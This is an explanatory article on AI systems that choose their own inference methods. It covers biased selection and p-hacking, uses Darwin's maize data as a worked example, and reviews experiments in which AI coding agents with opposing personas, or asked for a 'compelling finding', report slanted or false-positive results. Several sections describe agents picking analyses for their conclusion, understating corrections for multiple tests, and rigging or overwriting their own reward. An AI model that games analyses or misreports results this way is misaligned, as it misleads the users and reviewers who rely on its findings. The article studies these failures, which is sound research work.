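# Constraints on AI systems that choose their own inference methods

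## What does it mean for a learning system to choose its own inference method?

An inference method is the whole procedure that turns data into a conclusion, including the assumptions about where the data came from, the choice of which data to keep, the model, the statistical test and the rule for scoring the answer. For most of the history of statistics, people made these choices, but AI systems now make many of them. A language model working as a data analyst decides which variables to compare and which test to run. A program that builds machine learning models decides which of its attempts to submit. An agent learning what its user wants may decide whom to question and what to ask.

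Letting a learning system choose its own inference method is often very useful, as long as the system picks methods for their accuracy. But some systems gain from a particular conclusion, and they may engage in biased selection, which means choosing a method for its conclusion rather than its accuracy. Statisticians have worried about biased selection in human researchers for decades. With AI systems, there is also an engineering question of whether designers should hold the system to a mechanism that governs its choice of method.

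### One dataset, three answers

In 1876 Charles Darwin published the heights of 15 pairs of maize plants, which he had grown to find out whether inbreeding stunted growth. One plant in each pair came from a cross between two plants, and the other from a plant fertilised with its own pollen. The crossed plant was taller in 13 of the pairs, and across all 15 it was 2.62 inches taller on average. These results raise the question of whether the difference could be due to luck.

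The usual tool here is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when its p-value is below 5%.

The statistician Ronald Fisher, in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), tried two methods on Darwin's plants. One was the t-test, in which he divided the average of the 15 height differences by its standard error, an estimate of how much that average would vary from one sample to the next. The ratio was 2.148, just above the 5% significance threshold of 2.145, and Fisher judged the result "significant, though barely so". The exact p-value is 0.0497, according to the statistical software help page *Darwin's maize data of crossed/inbred plant heights* (R Documentation).

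The t-test assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. Fisher's other method, a randomisation test, drops that assumption. If the type of pollination made no difference, each gap could just as easily have gone the other way, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 equally likely patterns of pluses and minuses. Fisher found that 863 of them give a total at least as large as the observed one, and another 863 are as extreme in the opposite direction. Together these are 5.27% of the patterns, so the result is not significant.

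A sign test is simpler still, because it ignores the size of each gap and counts only which plant was taller. Of the 32,768 possible patterns in 15 coin tosses, 121 have 13 or more heads, and doubling that share to cover both directions gives a probability of 0.74%.

| Method | What it uses | p-value | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Size of each gap, plus a bell-curve assumption | 0.0497 | Yes, just |
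| Randomisation test | Size of each gap, no bell curve | 0.0527 | No |
| Sign test | Only which plant was taller | 0.0074 | Yes, easily |

The first two rows provide nearly the same evidence, though they fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. The sign test is different. In the two pairs where the self-fertilised plant was taller, it won by 6 inches and by more than 8. These large reversals weigh heavily in any method that uses the size of the differences, but the sign test counts them only as two losses.

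Another option is the Wilcoxon test, listed in R Documentation's *Darwin's Heights of Cross- and Self-fertilized Zea May Pairs*, which uses the rank order of the height differences within pairs. Hector and Buckley (2025), in *Reproducible Research Dynamic Document Example Video*, ignored the pairing for simplicity and compared the two groups of plants as wholes. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, runs from 0.42 to 4.82 inches. The paired t-test gives an interval of 0.004 to 5.23 inches, which only just excludes zero.

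A seed merchant who sells crossed maize could report the sign test, a rival could report the randomisation test on data from the same plants, and both could write a respectable methods paragraph. Fisher argued that the structure of an experiment must completely determine the statistical procedure, because otherwise "some other equally valid method of interpretation" might lead to a different conclusion.

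In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) use the term "analysis path" for the full set of choices behind a claim: the outcome, the suspected cause, the sample, the type of model, the control variables and the way of calculating uncertainty. They had AI agents generate analyses of one survey dataset to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. After methodological review, 4,392 analyses remained. About 71% of them gave a negative estimate, while others gave a positive one.

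### Choosing for accuracy and choosing for reward

Learning systems sometimes have good reason to choose their own methods. If the data follow a curve, a straight-line model will predict badly, and often nobody knows the shape beforehand. So analysts try several models and keep the one that predicts best, which statisticians call model selection. A standard way to do this is cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into, for example, five parts, fits each model on four of them and measures its error on the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been used once for testing, then picks the model with the lowest average error. In automated machine learning, software does all of this.

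In all these cases, the chooser aims for a small error on new data and has no stake in which model is selected. Let D be the data, m a method and m(D) the conclusion that m draws from D. A chooser that aims at accuracy ranks methods by their expected error, while one with a stake in the answer ranks them by the benefit it gets from m(D). The rankings agree if the benefit depends only on whether m(D) is correct. They differ once the chooser benefits more from one conclusion than from another, whether or not it is true.

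We can tell the two apart by imagining that the payoff is reversed and the data stay the same. Cross-validation would still pick the same model. The seed merchant would switch to favouring the randomisation test if he now made his money from self-fertilised maize.

None of this requires bad intentions. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, separate four ways of testing a hypothesis:

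- running the only test available
- picking one test from many before seeing the data
- running a single test, but one that would have been different had the data come out differently
- running many tests and reporting the best

Researchers accused of trying many analyses usually reply that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken believe them, but argue that their choice of test depended on the data. Their hypothetical example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when the questions involve health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain it by saying that men are more ideological, and there is also a theory to explain a pattern found only among women. The researcher runs one sensible test without noticing that different data would have led to a different one.

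This matters for the p-value because its definition includes the words "fixed the analysis in advance". The American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, *The ASA Statement on p values*, likewise defines it as a probability "under a specified statistical model". For a fixed analysis, a valid p-value falls below 5% at most 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the analyst chooses the analysis by looking at the same data, that guarantee can fail, and the reported p-value may overstate the evidence.

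The guarantee can fail even when the system's choice is not self-serving. Biased selection is the narrower case in which the payoff pushes the choice in a particular direction.

### Three kinds of system

The clearest case is the AI data analyst. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studies coding agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code. A researcher gives the agent data and a question. The agent explores the data, tries a few estimates, revises them and reports one. The paper cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used such agents.

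One approach treats the agent as a black box that maps a dataset, a prompt and some randomness to a chosen analysis. For example, an agent studying whether a minimum wage rise affects employment can look at teenagers or adults. Suppose it looks at both groups and reports on teenagers because the effect looks larger there. Even if it describes that analysis accurately and codes it without a bug, the p-value will generally be wrong, because the agent used the same data to choose the group and to test the effect.

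In this setting, the agent's gain can come from the prompt alone. A user who asks for a "compelling" finding has told the agent which kind of conclusion counts as success. Trying alternatives is also quick and cheap. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, an agent fitted 100 candidate models before choosing one to report, in roughly 15 minutes and for about $1.68.

Researchers can test whether an agent is selecting on results by giving it null data, which is built to contain no effect, so any effect the agent finds is false. Miao and colleagues made null data by randomly breaking the link between immigration and welfare attitudes. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated datasets with no effects, and agents often reported significant results anyway.

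Another kind of system is the research agent, which searches over candidate solutions to a technical problem. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Meta and run on old contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Its parts are unusually easy to tell apart, so it is useful for introducing some vocabulary.

The selector is the part of a system that chooses among inference methods or candidate solutions. In AIRA2, it is a central program that keeps a population of solutions and picks which ones to develop further. It ranks the solutions by score and gives higher-ranked ones a better chance of being picked. With three candidates and the simplest setting, the odds are 3:2:1. The scorer is whatever assigns the scores. AIRA2 runs its scoring in a separate container, a sealed-off computing environment, and the agents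 that write the solutions receive only the score.

The evaluation protocol is the set of rules for scoring: the data split, the metric, the stopping rule and the code that applies them. AIRA2's protocol splits the labelled data once, at random. The agents train on 80%. Scores on another 10% guide the search, with the correct answers hidden from the agents. The system uses the last 10% only to pick the final winner.

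That last slice is an example of held-out data, meaning data that neither the search nor the selector has used, kept for a later check. Once the system uses the slice to pick its winner, the slice is no longer held out, and only the contest's own test set can provide an independent check on that winner.

A score on any of these slices is a proxy score, which is what the evaluation measures. The true score is how well the model does what the designers want, such as working on new cases. A search can raise the proxy score without raising the true score.

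Some research agents also change themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A self-improving agent can update any of these. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, already rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but its practical success depended heavily on a human user who judged the output and removed the bad rules. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its code only when it can prove that the change increases its expected utility. This proof requirement is a gate, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a proposed change.

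The remaining setting, and the most abstract, is an agent that learns its own reward while acting. Programmers find it hard to write down exactly what they want, so they may have the agent learn its goal from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a problem with this approach using the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child will become a banker or a doctor, and adopts as its goal whichever career the parent names. Banking is the easier goal and yields a reward of 10, while medicine yields 1. The child may ask either parent, and the answer is final.

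If the parents are sure to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks, because the child only finds out something that was already true. A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts outside the agent's control. Suppose instead that the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", and the child knows it. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. This process is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can shift the process's expected outcome.

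If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent the child asks, so the process isn't riggable. But it is still influenceable, because the parents may disagree, and then the child's choice of parent determines the answer.

In the riggable case, the child is biased only in what it concludes about its own goal. Its predictive model, the part of an agent that forms beliefs about the world from its observations, correctly forecasts both parents' answers, and these accurate forecasts make the rigging possible.

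### What biased selection is not

Plain statistical error is different from biased selection. Darwin asked his cousin Francis Galton for help with the maize, and Galton sorted the plants in each group by height before comparing them, tallest against tallest. The result looked very regular, and he declared that crossed plants would always come out ahead under those conditions. Fisher called the sorting a major error that led Galton to greatly overestimate how conclusive the experiment was. Sorting would have made a win for the self-fertilised plants look just as regular, so the mistake didn't depend on who stood to gain, and a competent reviewer can spot it. Biased selection, by contrast, may involve no mistake in any single analysis. In the main experiment by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, including some that reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

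Falsifying data changes the record. If Darwin had recorded one of his two big reversals as a win, anyone with the original measurements could have caught him. The seed merchant's sign test gives 0.74% every time it is run on those measurements. Dropping observations is part of the inference method when it follows a stated rule, but comes close to falsification when done secretly.

An agent can also rewrite its reward signal, for instance by overwriting the file that stores its score, and then it doesn't need to reach any conclusion about the world. In biased selection, the scoring rule keeps running and the agent gives it a conclusion that scores well. The two are harder to distinguish in agents that edit their own code, because an agent may be able to change the code that computes its score, and choosing a better metric and rewriting the reward can then be the same edit.

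### Mechanisms above the choice

A meta-level mechanism is a rule or component that governs the choice of inference methods and that the selector cannot choose. Candidate mechanisms fall into four groups. Designers can fix the protocol by specifying the data split, metric, test and stopping rule before the system sees any results. They can separate the selector from the scorer, so that whatever picks the solutions cannot access the labels or the grading code. They can remove the incentive by building the system so that it gains nothing from choosing a method that makes its results look better. Or they can let the system choose freely and correct afterwards, as Gunsilius and colleagues do by rerunning the agent on subsamples of the data to estimate how much its choice depended on the result.

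## Why would a system pick the method that flatters its reward?

Designers wouldn't need these mechanisms if a system couldn't steer its own conclusions. One can prove in two lines that a system that always updates its beliefs by the same method can't steer its conclusions on average, by its own estimate. The proof fails once the system can choose between methods.

### Why a fixed method leaves no room for bias

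In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Imagine a program that checks whether a water pump is sound, using a sensor that shows either 1 or 0. The program's reward rises with its reported confidence that the pump is sound. Let H be the hypothesis that the pump is sound, and E the event that the sensor shows 1. Then:

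P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The last line is an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each reading is. So the program's expected posterior equals its prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If a 1 would make the program more confident, a 0 must make it less confident, and no plan for gathering evidence can raise its confidence on average.

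*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through a case that amounts to tossing a coin. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the other is that its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Both start at 50%. Five heads in a row raise the second hypothesis to 84%. The next toss has about an 80% chance of landing heads, which would raise the figure to 90%, and about a 20% chance of landing tails, which would lower it to 60%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is still 84%, and it would be the same if the analyst looked ahead to the next 100 billion tosses.

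Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the property to test language models by treating a model's belief at the start of its output as the prior and its belief at the end as the posterior. If the change in belief is predictable from the prior, the model isn't updating as Bayes' rule requires.

The proof assumes that the system uses one method for both readings, and that the posteriors are weighted by that method's own forecast of how likely each reading is. A system can get around the first assumption by result-dependent choice, picking a method after seeing the result it would give. It can get around the second by advance choice, committing beforehand to a method it knows will lean one way.

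### Choosing after the data

Suppose the prior probability that the pump is sound is 0.5. Method A assumes that the sensor shows 1 for 80% of sound pumps and 20% of faulty ones. Method B assumes that the sensor is wired in reverse, so it shows 1 for 20% of sound pumps and 80% of faulty ones. Both methods give each reading a probability of 0.5.

| Sensor reading | Posterior under A | Posterior under B | Report if the program picks the higher |
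|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The program always reports 80% confidence, though only half the pumps are sound. For each report, it applies Bayes' rule correctly to a stated set of assumptions, but the sensor reading has no effect on the result.

Yudkowsky describes an old case of this from 1631, when Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote that an accused woman's fear in prison was treated as proof of her guilt, and so was her calm. Anyone who followed a single trial would have seen only one of these arguments. Spee could spot the problem because he saw many trials. A reviewer who gets one report from the pump program has the same limited view as someone who followed one trial.

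Requiring the chosen method to fit the data well may not rule out the flattering method, which may fit better than the true one. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor starts out thinking that any success rate is equally likely. In the example, the true success rate is constant, and under that model the sixth start-up has a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count, which raises the chance to 80%. The probability of the observed history is 1.7% under the true model and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's. If the investor compares the two models by fit and ignores that he chose the break point after seeing the results, she will pick the false one.

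Fit imposes some limit, because the better a model explains the data, the less surprising the data are, and unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind by much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody can use one successful free throw to convince you that a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time.

In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) studies a persuader who has to supply the models before the data arrive. For example, a politician tells voters before an election that the count is fair, and also spreads a story that it is rigged. For a voter who expects him to win fairly, the fair-count story fits best if he wins and the rigged-count story fits best if he loses, so either result makes the voter more confident that he is the legitimate winner. Aina proves that with two possible signals and a 50-50 prior, a persuader can produce any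 pair of posteriors like this.

The same trick works on the pump. Suppose method C assumes that sound pumps always show 1 and that faulty pumps show 1 a quarter of the time. A reading of 1 then has an overall probability of 62.5% and gives a posterior of 0.8 that the pump is sound. Method D makes the same assumptions with 0 in place of 1. A selector that always takes the better-fitting method will use C after a 1 and D after a 0, and will report 0.8 every time. The selector's rule is neutral, and its designers could have fixed it in advance, but the bias comes from whoever chose the methods available to it.

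### False positives

Conventional significance tests have the same weakness. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If an analyst runs k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20.

Tests run on one dataset usually overlap, which makes the real figure lower. If all 20 tests were near copies of each other, the figure would stay close to 5%. The formula is still a useful guide to what happens when someone tries many different things and reports the best result.

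By Gelman and Loken's argument, k includes the tests that the analyst would have run on different data, as well as those actually run. Suppose the agent in the minimum wage example tests only the group with the larger gap in employment, whether teenagers or adults. If the groups are independent and equally large, the larger gap always has the smaller p-value. The agent's false positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if it had run both tests and kept the one with the smaller p-value, even though its log would show only one test.

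Gelman and Loken give the example of a 2013 paper that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers used arm circumference to measure strength, and the link they reported depended on the men's socioeconomic status. When they scored the American sample on the questionnaire from their Danish study, the result wasn't significant. After they dropped two questions that were unreliable in the US, the result became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the decisions still depended on the data.

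They also say that this wouldn't matter much with large effects, big samples and accurate measurements, since most reasonable analyses would then give similar results.

### The best of many noisy scores

Many AI systems choose by score rather than by p-value. A research agent might train ten models and keep the one with the highest validation score. Suppose each score is the model's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The winner's error was probably positive, so its score overstates its true quality on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

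Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best option, because otherwise it wouldn't have won. Its true quality is no higher than the best option's. So the winner's overestimate, meaning its score minus its true quality, is at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's must average zero or more.

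The table below shows how fast both problems grow, assuming independent tests and equally good options with independent, bell-curve errors.

| Number tried (k) | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 30 | 79% | about 2 |
| 100 | 99.4% | about 2.5 |

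Suppose 30 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, are tested on 1,000 examples. Each score would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so if the scores were independent, the highest would be about 82.6%. In practice the overestimate would be smaller, because the classifiers would share test examples and their scores would tend to rise and fall together.

The curse also weakens when some options are better than others. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the chosen option is the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) puts the expected overestimate in this case at 0.54 standard deviations, replacing their earlier figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error. The curse therefore fades more slowly than they had first thought.

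Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions. If all the scores are equally noisy, picking the highest is sensible, but it is a mistake to believe the winning score is accurate. Even an analyst who selects models purely for accuracy will end up with an inflated score, so the optimizer's curse differs from biased selection, although the arithmetic is similar.

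The choice gets worse when some scores are noisier than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each with a label estimating its contents. One label reads 50 and is almost exact. The other nine can be off by nearly 20, and the highest of them reads 60. The reader had put 45 coins in each of those nine boxes, so anyone who chose the box labelled 60 would have got 45 coins instead of about 50. Likewise, a selector that ranks inference methods by raw score will favour those with unreliable scores, such as a method that throws away most of the test data.

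Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate of the option's value, which lowers noisy scores the most. Ben-Haim asks in reply where the prior should come from. If the system that benefits from a high score also sets the prior, it could choose a prior that keeps the score high.

### Choosing in advance

Suppose the pump program must name its method before it sees the reading. If the readings are equally likely, it gains nothing, because A and B both give an average posterior of 0.5. But if the sensor tends to stick, and shows 1 nine times out of ten whether the pump is sound or not, the reading is uninformative and the correct posterior is always 0.5. A program that has learned about the fault can commit to method A and report an average posterior of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

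If the program could choose after the reading, it would report 0.8. So early commitment removes only 0.06 of the 0.30 inflation in the report.

This doesn't contradict conservation of expected evidence. Under method A's forecast, the two readings are equally likely, and the average posterior is 0.5. The program has a more accurate forecast of the reading, so it can predict which way method A's posterior will move. The economics paper *Information Validates the Prior* proves a similar result for two people, Anne and Bob, with different priors. Under certain conditions, Anne expects that giving Bob more informative evidence will bring his average estimate closer to her prior estimate. She can predict the direction of his update even though he can't. This can happen even if Anne is honest and her prior is wrong.

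Someone who chooses a method in advance can also favour a result by choosing which question the method answers. Suppose the seed merchant knows from past harvests that self-fertilised maize is usually slightly shorter than the crossed plant it is paired with, but occasionally much taller. Then crossed plants could be taller in most pairs even if the two types had the same average height. The merchant could publicly commit to the sign test before planting anything and be fairly sure of a significant result. His p-value would be valid for the question of which type is taller more often, but the result would still mislead a farmer who cares about average height.

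When a test is valid for its question, choosing it in advance can't push the false positive rate above 5%, whatever the chooser's motive. Requiring a system to register its analysis early therefore helps prevent it from choosing a method based on the results. But this doesn't stop a system that knows its options well enough from picking a biased method or a convenient question ahead of time.

### Selection without intent

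A system can end up biased without representing the bias to itself, just because some process tries several methods and keeps whatever scores well.

Suppose ten methods are equally good, but each one's score is off because of a permanent lean towards the rewarded conclusion and luck on the current dataset. If both vary between methods with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring method will score about 2.2 points too high on average, with half of that due to lean and half due to luck. If the designers run that method on new data with the same scorer, the luck disappears but the lean remains, so the score is still about 1.1 points too high.

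Training repeats this selection over many tasks. Luck tends to average out across them, but a bias that the scorer rewards keeps raising the score. Selecting only on results can therefore produce a system that already prefers methods with that bias when it is given a new dataset. Registering the method early would not catch this, because the preference would already have formed in training.

Psychologists and economists have built similar models of how people come to believe what suits them. In *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026), the mind unconsciously works out an accurate posterior and then adopts the belief with the highest expected value. In one example, a person's evidence gives only a 20% probability that the climate is changing dramatically. Believing that it is has a value of 10 if true and 2 if false, which averages 3.6. If the opposite belief has an average value of 2, the person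 will come to believe in dramatic climate change, despite having unconsciously judged it 80% likely to be false. Rigoli aims to make the theory precise, and he acknowledges that researchers still dispute how much motives shape beliefs. An AI system could likewise make accurate forecasts internally and still output inaccurate conclusions.

All these cases require a reward that depends on the conclusion. Suppose the designers instead penalise the pump program by the square of its error, counting a sound pump as 1 and a faulty one as 0. The flattering strategy of always reporting 0.8 now brings an average penalty of 0.34. That is worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the sensor and reporting 0.5, or the 0.16 from using method A honestly when the sensor works as A assumes.

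The available methods must also give different results, and the chooser, or the process that built it, must be able to see or predict those results. A program that knows nothing about the sensor's faults and has to commit before the reading has no reason to prefer A to B. AI agents tend to meet both conditions easily. They can run extra analyses with very little effort, and their training may have taught them a lot about how common methods behave on common types of data.

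Restricting how a system interprets its data can give it a reason to avoid some of that data. Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026), in *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, model an agent that updates correctly and then picks the belief its later self will act on. If it can pick any belief, more information never makes it worse off in expectation, but under some restrictions more information can hurt it. An agent that isn't allowed to believe what the evidence has ruled out, for example, may do better by avoiding conclusive evidence, like a patient who stays away from the doctor. An AI system under a similar rule could have the same incentive not to run a decisive test.

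## Do present AI systems pick flattering methods?

AI agents that analyse data often pick the method that gives the result their user seems to want. How often they do this varies widely with the model and the wording of the request. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave agents a dataset and varied the instructions, so it concerns agents that serve someone else's preference. Very little evidence exists about systems that choose methods to raise their own reward.

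### Agents with opposite beliefs

To test for biased selection, Miao and colleagues gave the same data to AI agents with opposing beliefs. They took four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of who the agent should be and what it believes. On immigration, one persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher laws and the other a scientist who wanted much looser ones. The researchers told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously, without telling them to reach a particular result.

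Twenty agents took on each persona, for a total of 160. They ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet 4.6 model. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results as it went, and then picked one of the 100 models to report.

On all four questions, the two groups of agents reported different results, each leaning towards its own belief. For immigration, 42 human research teams with known views had already analysed the same survey. The average estimates of the two human camps differed by 0.028, meaning 2.8 percentage points of support for welfare per percentage point of immigrants in the population. The two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The comparison is loose because the human teams didn't have to fit 100 models each.

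The agents disagreed far more than the humans about statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. The human camps differed by 0.6 on this scale. Miao and colleagues report a gap of 5.7 for the agents, while Gunsilius and colleagues read 4.2 off the published figure, which is still seven times the human gap.

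The two sides still differed on null data, which the researchers made by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years. The gap there was 0.008, or 40% of the gap on the real data.

Someone with good reason to think that immigration doesn't undermine the welfare state should check a contrary result harder. But readers take a reported estimate as evidence from the data, so if the analyst's belief has already shaped the estimate, readers who share that belief will count it twice. Having good reason for the belief also doesn't justify an estimate that favours it on the shuffled data, where the right answer was zero for both sides.

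### How the bias got in

Miao and colleagues logged every model the agents fitted, so they could see when the results of agents with opposite beliefs diverged. After the first round, the two groups had almost identical average results on all four questions. The gap then widened with each round, and widened again at the end, when each agent chose which model to report.

In one example, two agents looked at nearly the same small negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent noted them as a consistent pattern. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates and planned to add country fixed effects, which absorb stable differences between countries.

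Adding country fixed effects was a good next step, but across the thousands of analyses in the experiment, it made the positive result that the agent's persona favoured somewhat less likely. So the agent may well have had no idea where the new method would lead, and may have kept looking only because the first result didn't fit its persona. The other agent had no such reason to look further. An analyst who questions only unwelcome results will drift towards welcome ones, even if every question is sensible.

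Other choices had a larger effect. An agent could measure immigration by stock (the share of residents born abroad) or by flow (new arrivals). With the other choices held constant, using the stock cut the odds of a positive result to about a ninth, and using the flow multiplied them by about five. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had roughly twice the odds of using the flow. Across all the choices the researchers catalogued, those that pro-immigration agents favoured tended to give positive results, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

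The gap between the two sides remained when the researchers took away some of these choices by telling every agent to estimate the same quantity, using the migrant stock and a combined score for welfare support. The two sides disagreed again when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did the work with the GPT-5.4 model.

Miao and colleagues stress that most of the reports passed review. An AI reviewer passed 86% of them, at similar rates for both sides. On a random sample of 40, a majority of three human reviewers passed 78%. This is good evidence that slanted reports get past reviewers, but weaker evidence that the reports were sound. Reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, and another AI agent had already audited the code and repaired faulty statistics. The human reviewers often disagreed with each other. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%),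 about as often as two reviewers would if they passed 86% and 78% of reports at random.

The agents were also under more pressure than the phrase "a stated belief" suggests. Each opposing persona included a line about trusting one's own judgement on which findings are credible, and every round began with an instruction to recall one's perspective. It is unusual for an agent to be reminded of its politics ten times and required to fit 100 models.

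### Newer models ignored the personas

Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts on a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as before. Thirteen of the 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one.

In a follow-up test of two newer models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. The gaps in z-statistics were 0.4 and 0.2, both in the opposite direction to what the personas would predict.

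A second team reproduced the persona effect, but it appeared only in one generation of models. Nobody has shown why it disappeared. Newer models may be better at statistics, or personas may affect them less. Gunsilius and colleagues also cite Queen and Zou, who found that most results about language models fade or vanish within 15 months of publication. The same may happen to the results below.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

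The same newer models did badly on a different test. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half of the participants at each site entered the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured at 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome.

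The researchers told the agents to use a standard regression, but left them free to choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the details of the model. They asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. A valid test, fixed in advance, would give a significant result in about 5% of such trials. The agents' headline findings were significant much more often:

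| Model | Trials with a significant headline finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The problem came entirely from how Luna chose among analyses. When the researchers ran the code Luna had written on fresh data with no effects, it gave significant results 4% to 6% of the time, as it should. Luna also reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets made from the real data of three published economics experiments, in which the researchers had scrambled the treatment or invented a fake one.

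An agent doesn't need a sophisticated method to reach rates like these. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 tests, and 18 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time, which is higher than Opus's rate. Reaching Luna's 98% would take about 76 independent tests, which is easy for an agent that can also divide the participants by age, sex or site.

A simple script can do nearly as well at finding a flattering analysis. *p-hacking-skills* is a software package for studying p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a p-value below 5%. Its documentation describes a dataset with no effect and 25,920 acceptable ways to analyse it, of which about 5% give a significant result. One script starts from a sensible analysis, changes one choice at a time and stops when the result is significant. On data like this, it succeeds 64% of the time, after trying about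 25 analyses.

### What the prompt contributes

The request accounts for much of the 54% to 98%. The user asked for a compelling finding from data that contained none, so an agent that correctly replied "there is nothing here" would have failed to deliver what the user asked for. The prompt also invited free exploration, and someone looking for a lead for the next study might reasonably pick the smallest p-value. But it is a mistake to present that p-value as if it came from a test fixed in advance.

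The agents seem to have been partly aware of this. The prompt encouraged them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, and in reports with a significant lead, Opus, Sonnet and Sol nearly always included a correction somewhere for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count. Luna included one in only 58% of such reports. But the headline p-value the agents returned was never the corrected one. Depending on the model, only 7% to 25% of these reports gave the corrected figure in the opening, and 31% to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding.

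The same request did much less harm when the programme had a real effect. In another set of simulations, the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, with knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training. Luna chose an outcome with no true effect in 12 of 99 datasets. When the effect on employment was 9.6 points, it did so once.

Gunsilius and colleagues tried Luna on several requests, and its behaviour varied with the request. For all but the first request in the table below, they also reran Luna on subsamples of the data to measure how strongly its choice depended on the result. They classed a subsample as "favourable" if Luna's original analysis gave a p-value no higher than it had on the full data.

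| Request to GPT-6-Luna | Data | What Luna did |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse rigorously, as a scientist with strong views on immigration | Immigration survey | No agent reported a significant result that matched its persona |
| Give the team one compelling, defensible finding | Simulated trials with no effects | Reported a significant result in 97 of 99, and chose its original analysis again in 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others |
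| Lead a pro-immigration think tank's brief with the most compelling finding | Immigration survey | Chose its original analysis again in 16% of favourable subsamples and 6% of the others |
| Report the most statistically compelling finding on minimum wages | 1990s survey of fast-food restaurants | Chose its original analysis again in 13% of favourable subsamples and 7% of the others |

The comparison is imperfect because both the data and the wording differ. A neutral request on the same simulated trials would better measure the prompt's effect. But the wording can't explain everything, since four models given the same prompt ranged from 54% to 98%.

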